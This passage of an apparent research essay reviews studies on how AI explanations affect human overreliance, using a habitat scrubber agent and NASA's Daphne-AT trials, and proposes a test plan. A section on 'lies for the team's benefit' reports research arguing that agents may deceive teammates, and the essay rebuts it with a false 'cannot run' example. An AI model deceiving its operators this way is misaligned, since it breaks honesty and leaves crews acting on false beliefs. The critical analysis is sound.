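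The two results are compatible. A person can see whether a route through a maze reaches the exit. Highlighted words in a review show what influenced the system, but she still has to read the review to know whether the system was right. In the habitat, an operator can check "only 1,000 W free" by glancing at a power meter, while checking "the valve has stuck" might take an hour's inspection. She is more likely to accept the claim about the valve unchecked, although it is less certain.

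In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of explanation. They asked 26 people, most of them experienced with AI, to judge either whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or what profession a short biography described. Participants first judged 16 cases alone, then the same cases with advice from an AI system that was right on ten. For half the cases, a feature-based explanation showed how strongly each fact or word had influenced the system. For the other half, an example-based explanation showed the two most similar past cases, with the system's prediction and the true answer for each.

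| Average accuracy | Alone | With feature-based explanations | With example-based explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61% | 61% | 71% |
| Profession | 60% | 64% | 71% |

The AI system alone scored 62.5%, so people with examples did better than either people or the system alone. When the system was wrong, feature-based explanations made people less accurate than they had been by themselves, but examples did not. Some participants said the coloured highlights led them to scan the highlighted words instead of reading the text.

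The examples seem to have helped mainly by revealing the system's mistakes. When the system was wrong and a participant had been right alone, the participant still gave the right answer in 13 of 15 cases if the system had also been wrong on both examples, but in only seven of 13 if it had been right on both. Only the examples included true answers, so the comparison is not purely between two forms of explanation. But when the system was right and the participant had been wrong, examples persuaded people to change their minds less often than features did, especially for professions (58% against 72%).

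Chen and colleagues call their numerical results exploratory and cite an earlier experiment in which examples did worse than features. Still, their findings suggest that when an agent cites a past fault, it should also show whether it diagnosed that fault correctly.

Experiments with language models show the same problem. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested 308 people and found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people used a model's explanations, retrieved passages or both to decide whether claims were true. Their confidence in their wrong judgements still averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among people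 who had only the model's explanation, slower judgements tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.54), possibly because people spent longer on the harder claims.

### Lies for the team's benefit

An agent that models what its operator believes could also use that model to deceive her deliberately, if its designers let model reconciliation include statements the agent knows to be false. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to make him eat healthily.

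Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people recruited online what they thought of one teammate deceiving another. The participants imagined two teammates who were searching a building after an earthquake and could send few messages. In one scenario, a searcher falsely reports that an area is clear so that the other will search elsewhere. In another, a searcher has to explain a roundabout route. The true reason is that rubble blocks several places, but it is quicker to claim that one door is blocked. In some versions both teammates were human, in others a robot deceived a human, and in others a human deceived a robot.

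People split into two camps, for and against the deception. They were more willing to accept the false claim about the door than the false report about the area. About 60% approved of it when the deceived teammate was a robot. Approval disappeared when people learned that the teammate would probably find out, unless that teammate was a robot. Overall, people judged a robot that deceived a human much as they judged a human who did so.

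Participants were much more comfortable with a third kind of explanation, which was true but had played no part in the planning. In the scenario, the searcher says that two parts of the building are not connected on that side. Only 15% objected when both teammates were human, and even fewer when one was a robot. But such an explanation can also mislead a crew, as when the agent cites the power limit to explain why A is offline.

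Sreedharan and colleagues set out the case for allowing some lies, because a true explanation may take too long to send or understand, and the agent may have better sensors than the crew. They compare the issue to the long debate over whether doctors may prescribe placebos or withhold information from patients. They also cite the survey as evidence that the public is open to deception that is guaranteed to benefit the team. That reading is generous because the answers were divided, and the questions assumed the benefit by asking whether an untrue statement was fine "since it achieves greater teaming performance". An agent can't guarantee that benefit in practice. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that its information may be wrong, and that people may judge a lie that goes badly more harshly than an honest mistake.

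A crew has a further reason to object, because when circumstances change, they still have to act on what the agent told them. Suppose that, to stop anyone restarting A, the agent reports that A "cannot run", when it could still clean a little air. This report is short and keeps A off. But if B fails at noon, A is the only scrubber left, and B's 900 W becomes available to run it. An operator who believes the lie won't try. She only needed to be told "Don't restart A while B is running. Its valve has probably stuck", which is nearly as short.

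The crew would also probably discover the lie, since they can compare what the agent told them with its log at the debriefing. After that, they would have to ask whether every warning was true or only meant to make them act. They could spend minutes checking a genuine alarm because of a lie that saved ten seconds.

Every short explanation leaves things out. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that even a minimal explanation could count as a lie by omission if it relies on something the listener wrongly believes. A reasonable rule is that the agent may omit whatever wouldn't change what the operator does next, as long as she can get the full account on request. In an emergency, it can say "Leave A off, reasons to follow", so she knows it is withholding the explanation.

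### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is for the agent to state the strongest rival to its own account. In the mock trial, putting the defence's evidence into story order as well reduced convictions from 78% to 59%. According to Hastie and Pennington, a second coherent story makes people less certain of the first. The habitat agent could say:

> A's output dropped at 09:12. There is a two-in-three chance that a valve has stuck. Otherwise, a pressure sensor may have failed, and the bed may be fine. Could you please read the second gauge on the bed? If it is also high, the valve is the more likely cause.

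This gives the operator a quick way to choose between the two accounts, whereas "other causes are possible" would leave her with a vague doubt. But people may also come to doubt good advice. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* tested contrastive explanations, which argued both for and against a claim. People who read them were less confident than those who read retrieved passages, whether they were right or wrong. The agent should therefore mention a rival explanation only if it is reasonably likely and would call for a different response. If the agent adds a remote possibility to every message, the crew will learn to skip that part.

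A second remedy is to show how certain each link in the story is. Written out this way, the scrubber story becomes:

| Claim | Chance, if the claims above it are true | Quickest check | What changes if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valve in A has stuck | 67% | Read the second gauge on the bed | Look for another fault, starting with the sensor |
| The bed is full as a result | 90% | Compare the air entering and leaving A | A may be usable sooner |
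| A will be repaired by 15:12 | 80% | Review progress at 13:00 | Reconsider the evening exercise sessions |

Below the table, the agent should give the chance that all three claims are true, because people are unlikely to multiply the numbers themselves. Counts may be easier to understand than percentages, since Tversky and Kahneman found that people commit the conjunction fallacy much less often when asked about numbers of cases. The agent could write, "Out of 100 faults like this, all three claims would be true in about 48."

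Steyvers and colleagues provide some evidence that words can convey uncertainty too. They selected the responses in which the explanation's wording, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", matched the model's internal confidence. With those responses, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers reanalyzed existing answers, so nobody has shown that a system that adjusts its wording as it answers would do as well.

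The better estimates did not help people choose the right answer to the multiple-choice questions more often, apparently because they had nothing better to replace an answer they doubted. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. Doubt is more useful to a crew that can act on it, so the table includes a check for every claim. The probabilities also have to be sound. If the agent's 67% comes from a classifier that nobody has tested on worn valves, the crew could mistake a guess for a measurement.

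The third remedy is to ask for the operator's own judgement before showing her the agent's. *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested this, as well as two other measures: making people wait for the AI's advice and making them request it. Together, these measures reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and those who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than others.

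Judging a case before seeing the agent's advice only partly protects an operator from a misleading explanation. In the study by Chen and colleagues, participants first judged every case alone. When they had been right and the AI system was wrong, they gave the right answer again in only 13 of 31 cases with feature-based explanations. Participants often couldn't remember their earlier answers, so an agent should keep the operator's judgement on the screen beside its own and point out any difference.

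In the habitat, the agent could show the operator A's airflow and pressure readings and ask what she thinks has failed. If she answers "sensor" and the agent's diagnosis is "valve", they both have a reason to read the second gauge. This takes a minute or two and helps little if she knows nothing about scrubbers. It works best for decisions that can wait, such as whether to take A apart. If carbon dioxide is already close to its limit, the agent should tell her what to do first and ask for her diagnosis once the air is safe.

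## Testing whether the crew has understood

An operator with a false picture of the agent usually believes that she understands it, so asking her whether an explanation was clear won't reveal the problem. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers that tested AI explanations on people. Explanations tended to raise people's ratings of their own understanding of a system, but results were mixed when researchers tested what those people knew. A developer therefore has to test the crew's knowledge and decisions as well as ask for their opinions.

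### Stopping the task to ask questions

In a freeze-and-ask test, an investigator stops a simulation without warning, blanks the displays and asks about the situation. Mica Endsley developed the standard version to cover her three levels of situation awareness. In the scrubber case, the questions might be:

- Which scrubber is running, and on what setting?
- Why can't A run while B is on high?
- What will happen to the carbon dioxide if somebody exercises at 13:30?

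Each question has a correct answer, so the score doesn't depend on the operator's opinion of her own understanding. But the questions also test her memory. An operator who knows exactly where to find the projected peak may not have memorised it, because she wouldn't need to with a working display. After a few pauses, people also learn which items to expect questions about and start studying them.

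Multiple-choice questions make scoring easier but reward guessing. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, gave people four possible answers to each question about their machine teammate. If a share k of people know an answer and the rest guess, the expected score is

k + (1 − k) / 4

A score of 70% therefore means that only about 60% knew.

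Many experiments use a questionnaire instead. The Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks people to rate how much attention the task demanded, how much they had to give, and how well they understood the situation. It combines the ratings as

score = understanding − (demand − supply)

Suppose an operator rates her understanding at 5, the demand at 6 and the supply at 4, for a score of 3. If an assistant then cuts the demand to 4, her score rises to 5, although she understands no more than before. She would also get a high score if she were sure of something false.

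### Predicting the agent and explaining the plan back

To test an operator's mental model of the agent, an investigator can describe a new situation, ask what the agent will do, and compare her answer with what a copy of the agent does. The situation has to be one where different mental models lead to different predictions. Suppose one operator knows only that scrubber A's valve has stuck, and a colleague also knows about the power limit. If they have read the schedule, both will predict that the agent won't allow exercise at 13:30. A better question is whether the agent would start A beside B on high after a valve repair. The operator who knows only about the valve will say yes. Her colleague will say no, because the two scrubbers would need 1,300 W, which exceeds the power limit.

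A crew member can predict correctly for the wrong reason. If she expects the agent to be cautious about everything, she will often be right. The test also checks only her understanding of the agent, so she may correctly predict that it will keep A off without noticing that its diagnosis is wrong.

Having the operator explain the plan back can reveal false beliefs that nobody thought to ask about. She describes the situation in her own words, as she would to a colleague taking over, and two people score her account without knowing which explanation she received. They check whether she includes the suspected valve, the power limit and the ban on exercise, links each to the right consequence, and keeps the explanation's "probably". They also count any false claims she adds.

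A crew member could do well on the test by repeating the agent's sentences, so the investigator should follow up with a case that those sentences don't cover. Johnson's test of the Glaykos stories scored what people recalled of a mission, which doesn't show whether they understood it well enough to have taken it over.

### Workload and trust scales

The usual measure of workload is NASA's Task Load Index, in which people rate factors such as mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. A lower score is good if the explanation saved the operator work, but her score will also fall if she stops checking the agent's advice, and the scale doesn't distinguish between the two.

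Trust questionnaires have a similar weakness, because a high score is good only if the agent deserves it. Investigators have to vary how reliable the agent is and see whether trust changes with it. They can also measure trust through behaviour. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, a simulated system judged whether satellite data showed troops. It was right 67% of the time in one condition and 84% in another, and nobody told participants these figures. They could accept each judgement or review the data behind it. How often someone reviews the data suggests how much they trust the system, although they may also skip the review for lack of time.

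### Counting right and wrong advice separately

Understanding an agent better doesn't always lead people to rely on it more appropriately. In an experiment on predicting loan outcomes, He and Buijsman used analogies to explain how accurate an AI system was. The analogies made the accuracy figure easier to understand but did not lead people to rely on the system appropriately, perhaps because they overestimated their own ability. Investigators therefore have to look at what operators do with the agent's advice.

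A single score for correct decisions can hide an explanation's most dangerous effect. In a hypothetical trial, a crew receives a set of 40 recommendations, 30 right and ten wrong, without any story, and a matching set with a story.

| | Without a story | With a story |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 24 of 30 (80%) | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 4 of 10 (40%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
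| Correct decisions | 30 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Rejecting wrong advice is a correct decision, so the crew scores 24 + 6 = 30 without the story and 29 + 1 = 30 with it. The story made a difference that the total doesn't show. With it, the crew accepted five more right recommendations and five more wrong ones, which meant they accepted nearly everything.

Whether the story helps overall depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If rejecting a correct recommendation does 1 unit of harm and accepting a wrong one does w units, the total harm is 6 + 4w without the story and 1 + 9w with it. The story therefore does more harm than good whenever w is greater than 1. In the habitat, rejecting sound advice might lead to an unnecessary inspection, while accepting bad advice might leave the crew without a working scrubber.

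The story would look even better if the agent were more reliable. Suppose 38 of the 40 recommendations were right and the crew accepted right and wrong ones at the same rates as before. They would make about 32 correct decisions without the story and 37 with it, but with the story they would still accept 90% of the wrong recommendations. A trial in which the agent is nearly always right can't show whether an explanation causes overreliance.

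Some experiments with operators already use suitable tasks. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review, found that in six studies, about a third of those it covered, participants responded to proposals from the automation. In one, they acted as air traffic controllers and accepted or rejected advice on keeping aircraft apart. In another, they checked an agent's proposals for a drone mission against constraints they had been shown earlier.

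### Daphne in the laboratory

The most relevant spaceflight experiments concern Daphne-AT, an assistant from Texas A&M University that helps astronauts deal with life-support faults. It monitors the readings, suggests what has gone wrong and recommends a procedure. It draws largely on a knowledge graph, a database that links pieces of equipment to their known faults and the procedures for fixing them. Daphne only advises, so its users must decide what to do before any action is taken, whereas the scrubber agent has already shut A down when the operator reads its explanation.

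*Experimental Design & Pilot Testing for ECLSS Anomaly Resolution* describes a five-person pilot. The group then ran a laboratory study with 12 people, which Josan, Dutta and colleagues report in *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*. The participants were all graduate students with science and engineering backgrounds, and their average age was 25. Each worked alone in a virtual model of a space habitat and tried to resolve five faults with Daphne and five without it. One fault was a failure of the assembly that removes carbon dioxide.

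| Average result | With Daphne | Without Daphne | Difference, in standard deviations | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults resolved, out of five | 4.1 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.002 |
| Workload, out of 100 | 45.5 | 66.0 | 1.0 | 0.002 |
| Situation awareness (SART) | 5.2 | 4.4 | 0.35 | 0.052 |

The standard deviations in the table follow from the standard errors that Josan and colleagues report. The gains in performance and workload are large, even for such a small group. The gain in situation awareness is much smaller, and the full 2025 paper reports no significant change in the total score. Two parts of that score did improve, the ratings for understanding and for demand on attention, but ratings can't show whether participants knew more about the habitat.

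The study tested whether an assistant is better than no assistant, not whether explanations help. Without Daphne, participants had a manual of about ten pages, which was probably slow to search under time pressure. A shorter reference might have narrowed the gap.

### Daphne in NASA's practice habitat

The Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA) is a habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center where crews of four live for 45 days as if on a mission. The participants were engineers, pilots, nurses and other professionals. In *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*, Selva, Josan and colleagues describe the first mission with Daphne, in late 2021. Each crew member worked alone on six faults, three with Daphne and three without. The crew then worked together on six harder faults, three of them with Daphne.

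At that stage, Selva and colleagues wrote that all their results showed significant improvements in performance, workload and situation awareness. In later results, however, using Daphne made no significant difference to how long HERA crews took to resolve faults, according to Texas A&M Engineering.

Accounts differ on how many people took part. *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) reports 16 people on four missions, while Texas A&M Engineering reports 32 people in eight crews of four. The larger figure may include a second study, because project leader Daniel Selva has mentioned two at HERA.

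In TWiT's *This Week in Space 175 Transcript* (2025), Selva gave several possible reasons for the difference between the laboratory and HERA. The HERA crews were older and more experienced, and they had 45 days to get to know the equipment instead of two hours. They also had a better alternative to Daphne than the manual. It was a one-page emergency chart, based on those from the space station, that matches each pattern of readings to a fault and a procedure. Selva suspects that a chart is enough for simple or recurring faults, and may be faster, while an assistant should help more when nobody knows what is wrong.

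That is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it, because the people, their training and the alternative to Daphne all changed at once. Researchers could give students the one-page chart to see how much of the laboratory gain came from the slow manual, and give experienced crews a fault that isn't on the chart to test Selva's own suggestion.

The trust scores are just as hard to interpret. They averaged 30.7 in the laboratory, 26.0 for people working alone in HERA and 30.6 for HERA crews working together. The gap between the two groups who worked alone is 4.7 points, with a standard error of about 4.1, so it could easily be due to chance. HERA crews may have trusted Daphne more when they worked together, but at least on the first mission, the group sessions came later and used harder faults.

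Selva also said that Daphne was nearly always right in these experiments, so trust grew quickly. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about overreliance. A couple of airline pilots were more reluctant than others to use Daphne. Selva thought this was because they felt responsible for the outcome, and at least one of them was commanding the mission.

Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2022) report in *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* that speech recognition was much worse in the HERA habitat than in the laboratory, probably because of echoes. The software also needed a special dictionary for words that sound alike, such as "two" and "too". Crew members handling equipment wanted to talk to Daphne hands-free, which the system didn't yet allow. The group dropped the natural-language interface for the whole campaign.

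### Testing Daphne's explanations

Later laboratory studies examined the explanations themselves. *Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022) compared each participant's performance, trust, workload and situation awareness across two sessions. Daphne gave a diagnosis and a recommendation in both sessions but explained its diagnosis in only one.

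*Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025) also varied how often the agent was right. Thirty people were each assigned an agent of high, medium or low accuracy, and each person worked with that agent twice, once with explanations and once without. Performance, trust, situation awareness and confidence were higher with explanations. The agent's accuracy affected performance, workload and confidence but had no significant effect on trust or situation awareness.

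Explanations raised trust, but lower accuracy in the agent did not clearly reduce it. That is worrying, although the study's design may partly explain the result. The study tested explanations sensitively, by comparing each person's sessions with and without them. But it compared accuracy between groups of about ten people, which could easily miss a real difference. It measured performance by the number of faults diagnosed correctly and the time taken. As in the invented trial, we can't tell from such a total whether people accepted more of the wrong diagnoses.

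*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of explanation for faults that were easy or hard to diagnose with certainty. Basic explanations described in words how likely each cause was, while Advanced ones gave numbers and a detailed justification. For the scrubbers, a Basic explanation might be "A stuck valve is likely." An Advanced one might be "There is a 67% chance that a valve is stuck. The pressure in A's bed stayed high while it was emptying, and the airflow is normal."

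Participants did significantly worse when uncertainty was high, and Advanced explanations improved their performance particularly well in those cases. This supports giving the crew figures and evidence when the agent is unsure. But the Advanced explanations added both at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one helped. If only the evidence helped, giving "67%" without it might work no better than saying "likely".

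The abstracts of these studies give the direction of the effects but not their size, which a mission planner would need to weigh them against the time spent reading. Dutta and colleagues also describe a version of Daphne that would prompt its users for evidence. If the readings fitted both a clogged filter and a faulty sensor, Daphne would prompt someone to look at the filter, and would then update its diagnosis. This could improve the crew's understanding as well as the diagnosis, since the person who inspects the filter sees the evidence directly.

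### Comparing kinds of explanation

Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task*, compared types of explanation in a simulator where the situation keeps changing. They measured performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and which type people preferred. Measuring preference alongside performance is useful because the explanation people like best may not help them most.

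No study appears to have compared a story, an analogy and a set of shared symbols on the same crew task, but medical and general AI research has compared other kinds of explanation. *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* gave each participant one of three styles of reasoning. The inductive style, which argues from particular cases, was the most persuasive, even when the AI system was wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students each examine 80 chest X-rays with an AI system. Written explanations led them to rely too much on the AI. Combining written explanations with highlighted images worked best, which suggests that a crew might do better with a story beside a display than with either alone.

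The choice of participants matters as much as the type of explanation. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a 2026 study of skin disease that compared similar images, heat maps, written explanations and a prediction with only a confidence score. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, people without medical training trusted the written explanations whether right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. Incorrect advice did not mislead the clinicians in this way. A trial with students may therefore exaggerate how easily an explanation would mislead a trained crew, and the HERA results suggest it may exaggerate the benefits too.

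### A test plan for the scrubber agent

The trial needs people who resemble the crew, such as engineers and pilots who have trained on the scrubbers until they can run them without the agent. Twenty-four would be a practical number. Each would work with four versions of the agent in separate sessions:

- a recommendation with no explanation
- the recommendation with a status panel of shared symbols
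- the recommendation with a story
- the recommendation with an analogy and a plain statement of the facts

Each participant gets the four versions in a different one of the 24 possible orders. The symbols, story and analogy should carry the same facts, and the two texts should be equally long, because people tend to trust longer explanations more. Everybody should have the one-page emergency chart throughout, so that the test compares the agent with a good alternative.

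Each session contains 40 short cases, 30 of them with a correct recommendation. The explanation is sometimes unfaithful. *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI* (Prinster and Mahmood, 2024) is a precedent for varying the advice and the explanation independently. The study tested 220 physicians with correct and incorrect advice, two types of explanation and different levels of AI confidence.

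| Recommendation | Explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Faithful | 24 | "Keep A off. Its valve has probably stuck." The valve has stuck. |
| Right | Unfaithful | 6 | "Keep A off. There isn't enough power to run it." The log gives the valve as the reason. |
| Wrong | Faithful | 5 | "Take the valve apart. The pressure sensor reads high." The second gauge reads normal. |
| Wrong | Unfaithful | 5 | "Take the valve apart. Both gauges read high." The second gauge reads normal. |

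Sessions without explanations use the same 30 right and 10 wrong recommendations. Every wrong recommendation must come with evidence of the error that a trained operator could find in time, such as the second gauge. Otherwise, accepting it would be bad luck rather than overreliance.

Comparing the last two rows shows how much harm a false explanation adds to a false recommendation. From the faithful explanation, the operator learns that the agent relied on a single sensor, which gives her a reason to read the other gauge. The unfaithful one suggests that somebody has already checked that gauge.

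When the recommendation is right but the explanation is unfaithful, operators are correct to accept the recommendation, so the harm won't show up in the acceptance rate. *Fool Me Once?* found that such mismatches can hurt performance. The investigator should therefore add a follow-up question: "B is back on its normal setting and there is power to spare. Would you restart A?" An operator who believed the explanation will say yes, even though the valve is still stuck.

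A session would run as follows:

1. The investigator explains that the agent can be wrong, without saying how often.
2. The first ten recommendations are right, because a crew will usually have got used to a reliable agent before it fails.
3. For each case, the software records whether the operator accepts the advice, what she checks first and how long she takes.
4. At two unannounced points, the displays go blank and she answers questions at all three levels of situation awareness.
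5. She predicts what the agent would do in two new situations.
6. She explains the last case to a colleague who is taking over.
7. She rates her workload and trust at the end, so that the ratings can't influence her decisions.

At two minutes a case, the recommendations take 80 minutes. For each version, the results should include the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice and the difference between them. In the invented trial, that difference fell from 40 percentage points to 7 when the crew got a story.

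Ten wrong recommendations are too few to judge one person. If she accepts 40% of wrong advice in the long run, her result in a single session will typically be off by about 15 percentage points. With 24 people, the average is accurate to about 3 points if all decisions are independent. In practice it is somewhat less accurate, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. If the trial found no difference between two versions, it could probably rule out a 10-point rise in acceptance of wrong advice, but not a 5-point rise.

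The developers should decide before the trial what would count as failure. One reasonable rule is to reject any explanation that makes crews clearly more likely to accept wrong advice than recommendations alone do, even if crews like it and work faster. They should also look at each person's results. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested an AI system with ten sonographers estimating how far pregnancies had progressed. The system's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations cut it to 14.3 days, but this further drop was not statistically significant, and some sonographers did worse with explanations than without them.

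When the same people use all four versions, somebody who catches the agent in a false explanation may distrust it in later sessions, whatever the version. Varying the order spreads this effect across the versions but doesn't remove it, so the developers should also compare the versions using only each person's first session. After the last session, they should tell participants which explanations were false. They should test false explanations only on simulated equipment, since somebody might act on a false explanation of a real scrubber.

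A crew should then use the best version in a practice habitat for several weeks, with a few wrong recommendations spread over the stay. This would show whether the crew still checks the agent after a month of good advice, and whether they can hear and read its explanations while repairing something. Selva pointed out that participants always know a simulated emergency is not real, so even this trial can't show how a crew would react if the air were actually getting worse.
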